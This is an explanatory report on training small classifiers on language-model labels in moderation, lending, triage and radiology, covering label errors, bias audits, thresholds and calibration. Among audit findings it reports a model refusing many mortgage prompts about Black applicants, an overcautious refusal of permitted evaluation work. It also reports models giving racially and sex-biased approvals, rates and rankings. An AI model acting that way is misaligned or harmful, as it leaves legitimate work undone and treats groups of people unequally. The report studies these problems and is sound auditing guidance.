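# Small decision models trained on language-model labels: what they inherit, how to audit them and who answers for them

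## How a language model's judgments become a small model's training data

Many organisations have to apply a written rule to very large numbers of cases, for example to decide which posts break a platform's policy, which bank payments count as wages or which X-ray reports describe disease. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary language, can apply such a rule without training examples for the task. Running one on every case is slow and expensive, so some organisations use the model only to judge thousands or millions of past cases. Engineers then train a much smaller conventional program to reproduce those judgments, and that program handles new cases.

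The large model is the *labelling model*, because its verdicts serve as training labels. The program trained on those labels is the *small model*. Researchers often call the two models *teacher* and *student*, and call the training *distillation*.

### From an unlabelled case to a decision

A classified-ads site might forbid the sale of prescription medicines and hold half a million old adverts that nobody has checked. Its staff write a prompt containing the rule, the text of one advert and an instruction to answer only yes or no. They send this prompt to the labelling model for each advert in a chosen batch, and the answers become the labels. A bare yes or no is a *hard label*. Many language models can also return a probability for each answer, such as 0.7 for yes. This is a *soft label*, and it distinguishes clear cases from doubtful ones.

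The layout of the prompt can substantially change a model's labels. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at the video platform TikTok used a language model that also takes in images to look for sexually suggestive videos. With the whole guideline in one prompt, the model caught 22.1% of the violating videos in their test set. When they split the guideline into 17 short items, put each to the model separately and counted any yes as a violation, it caught 47.5%, but the share of flagged videos that were violations fell from 96.5% to 91.8%.

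Next the staff turn each advert into *features*, numbers that a small model can work with. In the simplest case these are counts of how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs. Logistic regression, the oldest of the usual small models, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Here x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. Training means finding the weights that make the following quantity, added up over all the labelled adverts, as small as possible:

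−[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

The symbol t stands for the labelling model's label, which is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or the probability itself if the label is soft. No term in the expression represents the truth about the advert. If the labelling model answered yes to every advert that mentions a harmless vitamin, a positive weight on the vitamin's name makes the total smaller, so training will tend to produce one.

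The fitted model gives each new advert a score. The site has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which its software takes an advert down. With a higher threshold, the software takes down fewer adverts from honest sellers but misses more adverts for medicines.

A chest X-ray project shows most of this sequence on real data. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 2,100 radiology reports for 14 categories of finding. Its instructions were to count uncertain findings ("cannot exclude") as disease and to ignore old ones. The researchers then used a laptop to train four image-recognition networks on these labels and the matching X-rays, without the reports.

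To check such labels, qualified people must judge some of the same cases, which form the *human-labelled sample*. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist label 210 reports. GPT-4o missed 12 of the 126 that the radiologist marked as diseased, a *false negative rate* of 9.5%, and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 84, a *false positive rate* of 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues apparently also used GPT-4o's labels as the answer key when they scored the networks. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a test set labelled by the labelling model measures only how well the small model agrees with it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which covers small classifiers that flag unsafe text, avoids this problem by not using the labelling model on any of the test cases.

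### What the small models are, and why people use them

Besides logistic regression, two families of small model are common. Boosted trees are long sequences of small flow charts (is income above this level? has the balance been falling?), each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They suit tables that mix numbers and categories. Compact text encoders, the best known being Google's BERT, are also language models, but they have at most hundreds of millions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. They convert a passage into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to pick a category. Unlike word counts, they take account of word order.

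People usually use them to save money, partly because a language model's labels cost less than human ones. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) priced a sentiment label from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, at about $0.002, against $0.11 from paid annotators. On that task, $1.10 of GPT-3 labels trained a classifier as good as one trained on $27.50 of human labels. Across nine tasks the saving ranged from 50% to 96%, but only on small budgets; when money was ample, human labels produced better models. Chen and colleagues put TikTok's bill for human annotation at tens of millions of dollars a month, and the cost of a label from a model run on the company's own machines at about 7% of the cost of a human label.

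The small model saves money on every case it handles. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, give a price of over $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the most capable language models. At $20, a case of 500 tokens costs one cent, so having the language model judge ten million cases costs $100,000. If it judges only 100,000 of them and a small model handles the rest, the language model costs $1,000, plus the engineers' time and the cost of running the small model. Yu and Zhao define the general problem as building the most accurate small model possible with at most N tokens spent on the labelling model and at most M parameters in the small one.

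Speed is another reason to use a small model. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a language model with 3 billion parameters processed about 2 texts a second, while a compact encoder processed about 90. TikTok's live moderation models take up only a few hundred megabytes because they have to keep up with a constant stream of uploads.

Privacy is only a partial reason to use a small model. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers, so new records stay in-house, but the training cases must still be sent outside for labelling unless the organisation runs the labelling model itself, as TikTok does. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the language model only the names and types of a table's columns. The model writes candidate rules such as "age ≥ 20", and ordinary software arranges them into a decision tree using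 a few labelled cases.

Another advantage of a fixed small model is that it normally gives the same answer to the same input until someone replaces it, while the provider of a hosted language model may change that model at any time. But when the rule changes, the small model keeps applying the old version until engineers relabel the data and retrain the model. TikTok, for example, revises its guidelines as often as monthly. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes an alternative in which a platform puts its policy in the prompt of a language model that judges posts directly, so moderators can change the rule by editing text.

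### Errors, group bias and value judgments

A small model can inherit three kinds of problems from its labels. An *error* is a label that is wrong by the standard the organisation meant to apply. *Group bias* is a difference between groups of people in labels or error rates that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A *value judgment* is a choice between defensible labels that the facts of the case do not settle. The examples below are invented.

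| | Error | Group bias | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The labelling model takes a monthly salary for a one-off gift and marks a steady earner as having no regular income. | Among applicants with the same income and debts, those who write in non-native English get "high risk" more often. | Should one payment missed during a hospital stay count against an otherwise clean record? |
| Triage (ranking patients by urgency) | A note says "denies chest pain" and the label says "chest pain". | Women get a less urgent level than men with the same symptoms. | The written scale allows either of two levels for a frail patient with a mild fever. Which should apply? |
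| Moderation | A news report quotes a slur and gets the label "abuse". | Harmless posts in one dialect get "abuse" more often than harmless posts in another. | How much offence may a joke about religion give? |

The columns overlap in practice. Chen and colleagues broke down their most elaborate labelling model's mistakes on sexually suggestive content by the language of the video. The false positive rate was 13.2% in the language group where the model did worst and 8.6% overall. Each of those false positives is an error, and the gap between the groups is a sign of group bias. The right label for some of the disputed videos may also depend on a value judgment, such as how much bare skin is too much.

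A *random error* is a wrong label that nothing in the case predicts, so it tends to average out over many examples. A *systematic error* recurs on cases that share a feature, like the vitamin adverts, and the small model can learn it. Group bias can survive even when engineers delete race or sex from the data, because a permitted input such as a postcode or a turn of phrase may be a *proxy* that reveals who belongs to which group. Testers usually look for this bias with a *paired-profile test*, in which they give a model two cases that are identical except for a sign of race, sex or another trait, and compare the answers.

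### Where the practice came from

Distillation is older than today's language models. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described its best-known form in 2015, when they trained a small neural network on the probabilities a larger one assigned to each possible answer, so that the small network would keep much of the larger one's skill. The larger network had usually learned its task from human labels, so the small network's judgments were still based indirectly on human ones.

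Another approach replaced most hand-labelling with crude rules. A programmer might mark every bank payment containing "payroll" as income, accept that some labels would be wrong, and train a classifier on the result. Hospital researchers similarly labelled X-rays with programs that searched the written reports for disease names. Zhang and colleagues note that these programs often fail when doctors word things differently.

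Labelling with a language model combines the two traditions. Like the crude rules, a language model needs few or no human labels, and like the large network, it produces outputs that a smaller model can copy. In 2021, Wang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this approach, using GPT-3 as the labelling model. By 2024, social scientists were using it to code texts. Pangakis and Wolken proposed a standard workflow in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) and tested it with GPT-4 on 14 classification tasks from published studies.

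### Who does this today

Content moderation is the best-documented example. Chen and colleagues report that a system in daily use at TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day, and that its labels go into training data for the small models that moderate the platform. For straightforward subjects, the system accepts a label automatically only when the labelling model's probability is very high or very low. A person labels the rest, and a second person decides if the first disagrees with the model. For harder subjects, the model replaces one of two human reviewers. Human labelling work fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content and by 85% for misleading promotions. The moderation pipeline, rather than the labelling system, removes videos, and it has its own review and appeal stages. The only scores Chen and colleagues report for TikTok's small models are for versions trained on human labels,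 so it is unclear how well models trained on the system's labels perform.

Evidence from other moderation sources is more limited. In *MatchLM2Lite* (2026), a light model meant for live use learns from a large model's scores to detect reproduced content, a clear case of training on soft labels. In 2023, OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 to label posts from a written policy and mentioned the option of training "a much smaller model" on the results, but that doesn't show that anyone had done so. Not every platform that uses language models trains a small one to copy them. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video system in which a first stage that needs little compute passes only the risky videos to a large model, which judges them itself.

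In lending, the documented use is in categorizing bank transactions, one step before the loan decision. Plaid, an American company that supplies lenders and budgeting apps with customers' bank data, has to turn strings such as "DIR DEP ACME CORP PAYR" into categories such as wages. *Universal Transaction Categorization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how its engineers refined a language-model pipeline until its labels agreed with human ones more than 90% of the time, generated about a million labelled transactions, and trained a BERT encoder on them. That encoder went into production within weeks, and a larger one has since replaced it. One of the products it feeds is a set of categories designed for credit underwriting. An earlier company post, *Agents in Action* (Chetlapalli and Vira, 2025), also lists credit among the uses that need such labels.

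Plaid's credit score comes from a different model with different labels. *How we built LendScore* (Manning, 2025) describes boosted trees trained on 1.44 million credit accounts, labeled by what borrowers did, such as whether they fell 90 days behind within a year. Transaction categories enter only as inputs, through features such as the ratio of income to total outflows. A miscategorized wage payment can therefore lower someone's score, but no language model has judged whether that person deserves a loan. These sources do not show any lender training a small model on a language model's approve-or-decline verdicts. Lenders also have less need for such verdicts, since repayment records supply labels for the loans they have already made. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression remains the default in regulated retail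 lending, partly because regulators accept the scorecards that lenders build with it.

A deployed example from recruitment comes closer to judging a person. *LANTERN* (2025) describes a system for distilling large language models that includes a small encoder. The encoder rates how well a user fits a job, and the rating appears on the job's page.

The health-care examples are research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues worked on a small subset of a public archive, and no patient's care depended on the result. Alnazzawi (2026), in *Leveraging free-text clinical records for heart disease classification through structured feature mapping*, used Meta's Llama 3.1 much as Plaid uses its labelling model. Llama filled in 13 items, such as age and type of chest pain, from clinical notes. A small network learned to do the same, so new notes no longer needed Llama. Boosted trees then used the items to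 predict whether a patient had heart disease. The trees had learned from an older dataset of 303 patients with recorded diagnoses, and the headline accuracy of 83% comes from that dataset, not from the notes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tests seven language models on the records of 39,375 patients, without a small model.

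## Deciding what the label stands for

Before anyone writes a prompt, the organisation has to decide what a "yes" will mean, and that choice involves a value judgment. A lender could attach at least three labels to the same loan application. "The borrower repaid" is a *later outcome*, which someone can look up once it has happened. "The applicant has two years of steady income, as clause 4 of our lending policy requires" is the *application of a written rule*. "This applicant looks creditworthy" is an *opinion*.

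An outcome label is wrong if the record does not match what happened, for example because a repayment went to the wrong account. A rule label is wrong if it conflicts with the text of the rule or the facts of the case, and a second reader can usually check both. An opinion label can be checked only against other opinions, so it is wrong if the experts the organisation trusts would reject it. If those experts disagree, there may be no right answer.

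A language model can apply a rule if the prompt contains the rule and the case file contains the facts. It can also give an opinion, though not necessarily the one the lender's credit officers would give. It cannot supply an outcome. When asked whether a borrower will repay, it makes a prediction, and a builder who stores that answer in a column called "repaid" is recording an opinion as an outcome.

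### An accurate label for the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the classic demonstration of how much this choice matters, though it involves no language model. It examines a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but insurance records don't measure need, so the developers trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

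The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. Closing that gap would have raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

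The researchers then trained three models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The models differed much less on the usual measures of performance. For example, the patients the cost model picked accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and those the chronic-condition model picked accounted for 12.1%. The program's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

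Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, distinguish the target, which a system is supposed to predict, from the label, which its builders train it on. Here the target was need and the label was cost. With a language model, a single ambiguous word in the prompt can create the same mismatch. An instruction to mark "high-risk patients" doesn't specify whether the risk is of dying, returning to hospital or running up a large bill.

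### Loans that nobody made

Repayment is a good outcome label for lending, but it exists only for people who got loans. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), public data from the American online lender LendingClub for 2012 contain 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so 86% of the applications have no repayment record. About 46% of the applications had a credit score below 660, and none of those led to a loan, so a model trained on the issued loans has no examples from that range.

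Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid from how accepted ones did. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites tests from 2004 in which Crook and Banasik found that the assumptions reject inference requires held only under narrow conditions. Another statistical remedy needs a *shadow variable*, a fact about applicants that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined two credit datasets and found no usable shadow variable in either. This is unsurprising, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any fact that helps.

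A language model is appealing at this point because it will judge any application. Researchers can test its judgments only on loans with known outcomes, and on those loans language models have generally ranked borrowers by risk less accurately than small models trained on repayment. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs on LendingClub loans of 0.61 to 0.67 for three fairly small open language models and 0.73 for boosted trees.

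A much stronger language model also did worse than a small model on a different set of records. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 twelve solved examples and then the records of 2,000 credit-card customers. Its AUC was 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Claude caught more of the defaulters (47% against 37%), but it also flagged more people. Adding its verdicts to the forest's inputs did not improve the results, probably because both models used the same table. A language model that also read an applicant's documents might help, but Datta and Prahallad did not test this.

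*VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the card company Visa, tested several of the most capable commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on payment records. The task was to spot a rare event that Visa does not disclose. At the false positive rate Visa uses for the comparison, the commercial models caught none of the events. A model with only a billion parameters, trained on billions of past records with known labels, caught 38.3%. Newer commercial models ranked the records better than older ones, so this result may soon be out of date.

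None of these tests covers rejected applicants, and scoring them with a second model does not show whether they would have repaid. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a scorecard developed on approved small-business borrowers in Malaysia rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants, none of whom has a repayment record, as high risk. The paper takes this as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine risk, although the scorecard would have produced the same ratings if it had learned the assumptions behind the original rejections. A lender can find out directly by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting some losses.

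Using real outcomes as labels does not guarantee equal treatment either. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans from an American online platform, with race and sex inferred largely from names. They concluded that the platform's risk model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. They could compare the model's predictions with repayments, which is impossible when a language model has labelled a fictional loan.

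### An urgency level is a nurse's judgment

Hospital databases usually hold an urgency level from 1 to 5 for each emergency visit. This level is a nurse's quick judgment, guided by a written scale, but it is easy to treat as a fact about the patient because it is stored alongside blood pressure and temperature.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with three sets of triage labels. These came from nurses' first assessments in American hospital records, experts' later reviews of Korean cases, and worked cases in the official handbook of an American triage scale. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o matched the handbook in 79% of cases, the nurses in 57% and the Korean experts in 52%. The handbook describes its cases more fully, which may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues also point out that triage practice varies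 between hospitals and that staff often learn it on the job, so a language model has probably never read the local rules.

When the researchers showed GPT-4o 40 similar past cases for each new patient, agreement rose to 68% with the nurses and 72% with the Korean experts. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the label is for. Some of the nurses' levels were mistakes, so the model is not always wrong when it disagrees with them, and some of the added agreement may come from copying their mistakes.

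A hospital could avoid the problem by labelling a later event, such as admission to intensive care within a day. But treatment can change that label. If a patient stayed out of intensive care because doctors saw them immediately, the case would be labelled not urgent. Obermeyer and colleagues had a similar worry about their health measures and ran separate checks to rule out a large effect of the extra care.

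### Gaps in a written policy

Even in content moderation, which seems the easiest case because the platform has a written rule, the rule can leave the right label unclear. The classified-ads site's ban on selling prescription medicines does not settle how to label someone giving away leftover insulin, someone asking to buy antibiotics, a farmer selling worming tablets for sheep, or a cream that needs a prescription in one country but not in the next. The site's old adverts might include all of these.

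If the prompt allows only yes or no, the labelling model decides every case the policy leaves unclear. Human moderators often disagree about such cases, but they can ask a supervisor. A single language model may interpret the same gap in the policy the same way thousands of times, and the small model can then learn that interpretation as if it were part of the policy. The site's staff didn't choose this interpretation and may not notice it until a farmer complains.

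A simple precaution is to give the language model an extra answer option, "the rule does not settle this". Policy staff can read a sample of those cases, decide them, and write the decisions into the prompt before the main labelling run. This takes some time, and it will miss gaps in the rule where the model chooses an ordinary label instead.

### Who bears the cost of doubt

Prompts often contain a fallback for doubtful cases, such as "if unclear, choose the negative". The fallback determines who bears the risk of a wrong label. On the ads site, it protects honest sellers but leaves buyers exposed to some illegal medicines. In triage, an instruction to choose the less urgent level when in doubt keeps the queue short but puts patients whose urgency is unclear at risk. Zhang and colleagues' instruction to count uncertain X-ray findings as disease does the opposite, and in a working clinic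 would send more healthy people for further tests.

Suppose 1,000 adverts are unclear and 300 of them break the rule. Either fallback answer causes errors, because "no" leaves 300 illegal adverts online and "yes" takes down 700 legal ones.

Wording can shift labels even when it does not mention doubt. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, by now an old model, to predict the results of 10,000 LendingClub loans. Given the same facts about each loan, the model predicted that 1.7% would end in default when told to answer as the borrower, and 36.1% when told to answer as an expert in credit risk. The true figure was 12.3%. The expert role made the model predict far more defaults but hardly improved its ability to tell good loans from bad ones (the AUC rose from 0.505 to 0.546). If a lender had used these answers as approve-or-decline labels, changing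 the role in the prompt would have raised the number of refusals from about 170 to about 3,610.

### Turning unequal costs into a threshold

A more open way to handle doubt is to keep it in the label, as a probability or an "unclear" mark, and to deal with the costs when choosing the small model's threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

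p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in dollars or in any other unit. The costs below are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Flag if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a loan as likely to default, counting only the lender's money | $400 | $3,600 | 10% |
| The same, adding $800 for the harm to a good borrower who is turned away | $1,200 | $3,600 | 25% |
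| Move a patient up the queue as urgent | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Remove an advert as selling prescription medicine | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Remove a joke about religion as abusive | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The lender refuses an applicant with a 15% risk of default under the first row and approves the loan under the second, because the rows differ in whose losses the lender counts. Lee and colleagues note that rating a patient's urgency too low is more dangerous than rating it too high, but someone still has to decide whether it is 5 times or 19 times as bad.

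The table also determines the fallback for the 1,000 unclear adverts. If missing an illegal advert is three times as bad as wrongly removing a legal one, answering "no" causes 300 × 3 = 900 units of harm and answering "yes" causes 700, so "yes" is the better fallback even though "no" sounds more cautious. If the two errors were equally bad, "no" would be better, at 300 units against 700.

This arithmetic works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. Language models' scores can be far from calibrated. In the Visa test, one record in ten was positive, yet half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were about 0.965 or higher. Another model, Perplexity-Decider, gave 99.9% of records a score between 0.59 and 0.69, so every threshold in the table except the last would have flagged nearly everything. The three best models had average scores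 between 0.06 and 0.11, much closer to the true rate. Dou and colleagues calibrated the scores before measuring performance, and a builder using soft labels this way would have to do the same, with known outcomes or a human-labelled sample.

The builder should also allow for the harm from wrong decisions only once. If the prompt already tells the labelling model to answer "yes" when in doubt, a low threshold allows for the same risk twice. Telling the model to answer "no" when in doubt is a harder mistake to repair, because a doubtful advert for insulin then gets the same hard label as an advert for a bicycle, and lowering the threshold later may not restore the difference.

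### When to refuse a language model's labels

Whether a label is good enough depends on its use. Adebamowo and colleagues make this point about health data in general, and it applies here too: urgency labels that are adequate for planning next month's staffing may be inadequate for deciding who waits tonight. For decisions about individual people, any one of these conditions is a good reason not to train on a language model's labels:

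- The label is supposed to record a later event that nobody observed, as with rejected loan applicants. The builders should leave those cases unlabelled or find a way to collect outcomes.
- Reliable outcomes already exist for the kind of people the small model will judge. It should learn from those.
- The label would measure the wrong thing even if every single one were correct. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about this, namely whether the thing predicted is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.
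- The decision depends on something the labelling model cannot see, such as a hospital's unwritten triage practice or how pale the patient looks.
- Qualified people cannot describe a case in which the label would be wrong. "Looks creditworthy" usually fails here, and without such a standard a human-labelled sample cannot measure the error rate.
- Rewording the prompt without changing the rule changes more labels than the organisation could defend to the people affected.
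- Nobody with authority over the policy has approved the fallback for doubtful cases.

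## Testing the labelling model for unequal treatment in lending and triage

Once an organisation has settled what its label means, it can check whether the labelling model gives the same label to people who differ only in race, sex or another trait. It can do this before the main labelling run. Even a small gap matters because the labelling model repeats it across the whole training set. In one audit described below, a model recommended approval 1.3 percentage points less often for loan applicants with typically Black names. At that rate, 100,000 such applications would get about 1,300 more refusals than the same applications with typically white names. A small model trained on these labels can learn the pattern if its inputs contain a proxy for race.

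The audits in this section all tested language models directly. None trained a small model, so they measure the labels but not how a small model trained on them would behave.

### Running a paired-profile test

The tester starts with *base cases*, ideally files from the batch awaiting labels, in the layout that the labelling prompt will use. Borderline cases are the most useful, because when a model approves nearly everyone, its decisions can differ little between groups. The tester makes copies of each case that differ only in what signals the person's group, and sends each copy to the model as a separate request.

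The tester can signal a person's group with a plain statement ("Race: Black"), a name, or a fact such as a city or university. A statement is unambiguous, but an automated system will rarely receive one. Names are more realistic, though they also suggest social class. With only one name per group, the tester cannot tell whether the group or that particular name affected the model's output, so Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend using several.

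Both groups must get exactly the same cases. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a side experiment that failed to do this. Its schedule happened to put Black names on weaker job applications (average rating 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with white names). The raw numbers for one version of the prompt showed a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but comparing similar applications reduced it to 0.01.

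For a yes-or-no label, only the pairs in which the two copies get different answers carry information. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named copy gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named copy does, and n the total number of pairs. The gap is (b − c) / n. McNemar's test, the standard check on whether such a gap could be chance, uses

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

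*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of job applications. Only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and χ² is about 186. If the model treated both groups alike, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For ratings or interest rates, the tester averages the differences within pairs instead.

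Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also repeat some prompts unchanged. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models in clinical tasks in which 2.5% to 23.7% of such repeats led to a different action. In their own earlier triage audit, swapping the patient's sex changed 9.9% to 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. A figure like that means little without the rate for unchanged prompts to compare it with. It also counts changes in both directions, so it can be high even when neither sex does worse overall.

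Before running anything, the tester should work out how small a gap the test could find. A common formula gives the gap that a test would detect four times out of five:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and n is the number of independent pairs. For a yes-or-no label each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so s is roughly the square root of the share of pairs with different answers. In the GPT-3.5 test that share was 5.8%, which makes s about 0.24 and gives these limits:

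| Independent pairs | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 24,024 | 0.4 percentage points |

Asking about the same few cases repeatedly does not add independent pairs. One part of Young and Matthews' study used only six cases. If each case counts once, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for comparisons of seven kinds of patient with a white man. Such corrections are needed because, with 36 comparisons and the usual 5% limit, about two would look significant even if the model treated everyone alike.

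Testers can also add a known penalty to one group's results and check that the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with triage rankings, they estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish added gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. This method tests whether the sample is large enough and the arithmetic is correct. It cannot show whether the model recognised a name as typically Black, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

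### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues report the most detailed lending audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025). They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, giving the applicant's race as Black or white and the credit score as 640, 715 or 790. The prompt also listed the income, debts, loan amount, property value and state. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

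The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was wider for weak applications, reaching 13.3 points at a credit score of 654. The interest rates it recommended were 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants on average and 0.47 points higher at a score of 654. On an average loan, the 0.47-point difference would cost the borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

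Bowen and colleagues also expressed the racial gap in credit-score points, by comparing the effect of race with the effect of the score. For GPT-4 Turbo, 61 extra points on the score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points equals about 120 points on the score. On average across the models they tested, Black applicants needed a score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and over 20 points higher to get the same interest rate.

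The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all available by April 2024. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the results for approvals varied. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved 99% to 100% of applications, so their approval rates could hardly differ by race. An audit of yes-or-no labels should therefore test a graded answer too, such as an interest rate. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all the prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, often citing the mention of race in the prompt. A labelling run that dropped the unanswered cases would have left Black applicants underrepresented in the training data.

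With GPT-4 Turbo, the gap depended heavily on how the prompt conveyed race and on a few added words:

| Signal of race, and any added instruction | Approval gap | Interest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race stated, "use no bias" | none detected | 0.14 points |
| Race stated, "comply with" fair-lending laws | about 2.5 points | about 0.25 points |
| Typically Black or white name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
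| City with the state's largest or smallest Black share | none detected | 0.06 points |

Bowen and colleagues put the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. It removed the approval gap across the range of credit scores but only about 60% of the interest gap, so a team that checked only approvals would have concluded that the problem was solved. They tried the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo, so it would need to be tested again on any other labelling model.

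Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that such instructions hide an association that remains inside the model. For a builder who needs only the labels, a later change to the prompt could then bring the gap back. They tested five open models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt included race and the main financial details, all five models recommended higher average interest rates for Black applicants, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points.

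### Newer models and a gap that changed direction

None of those mortgage results comes from a recent model. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues covers more generations, with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, all tested on the same job postings and prompt. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among recruiters at large American companies.

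Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, after correction for the number of tests. Two more leaned the same way less firmly, and four showed no clear gap. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men and ten of the 12 later models in that test favouring women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is the further training developers use to improve a model's behaviour, but they did not test this. A single model is also weak evidence about 2023 models as a whole. A preference for Black candidates is still unequal treatment, and a small model could learn it as easily as the older preference for white ones.

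Vohra and Ravikiran tested for unequal treatment in lending and triage as well as hiring. They attached 40 names to each of 12 profiles per field and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in each field and response format, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

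The size of the gap this result rules out depends on the format. With ratings, the test could have detected gaps as small as about 0.04 points in lending and 0.03 in triage, which are small on a five-point scale. With rankings, the smallest detectable gaps were 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage. The study set out to check an earlier result from charity aid, where the largest ranking gap was 0.067 positions. The test could have missed a gap of that size in lending or triage.

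Most labelling runs judge one case at a time, so the wide limits on rankings matter less than the limits on ratings and yes-or-no answers. For yes-or-no answers, Vohra and Ravikiran report a limit only in hiring, of about half a percentage point. The ratings slightly favoured Black names in hiring and lending, by about 0.05 points in each. Gao and colleagues found the same direction in later models, but this difference is too small and uncertain to rely on. With only 12 profiles per field, it is also hard to say how far these results apply to a lender's own files.

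### Emergency care

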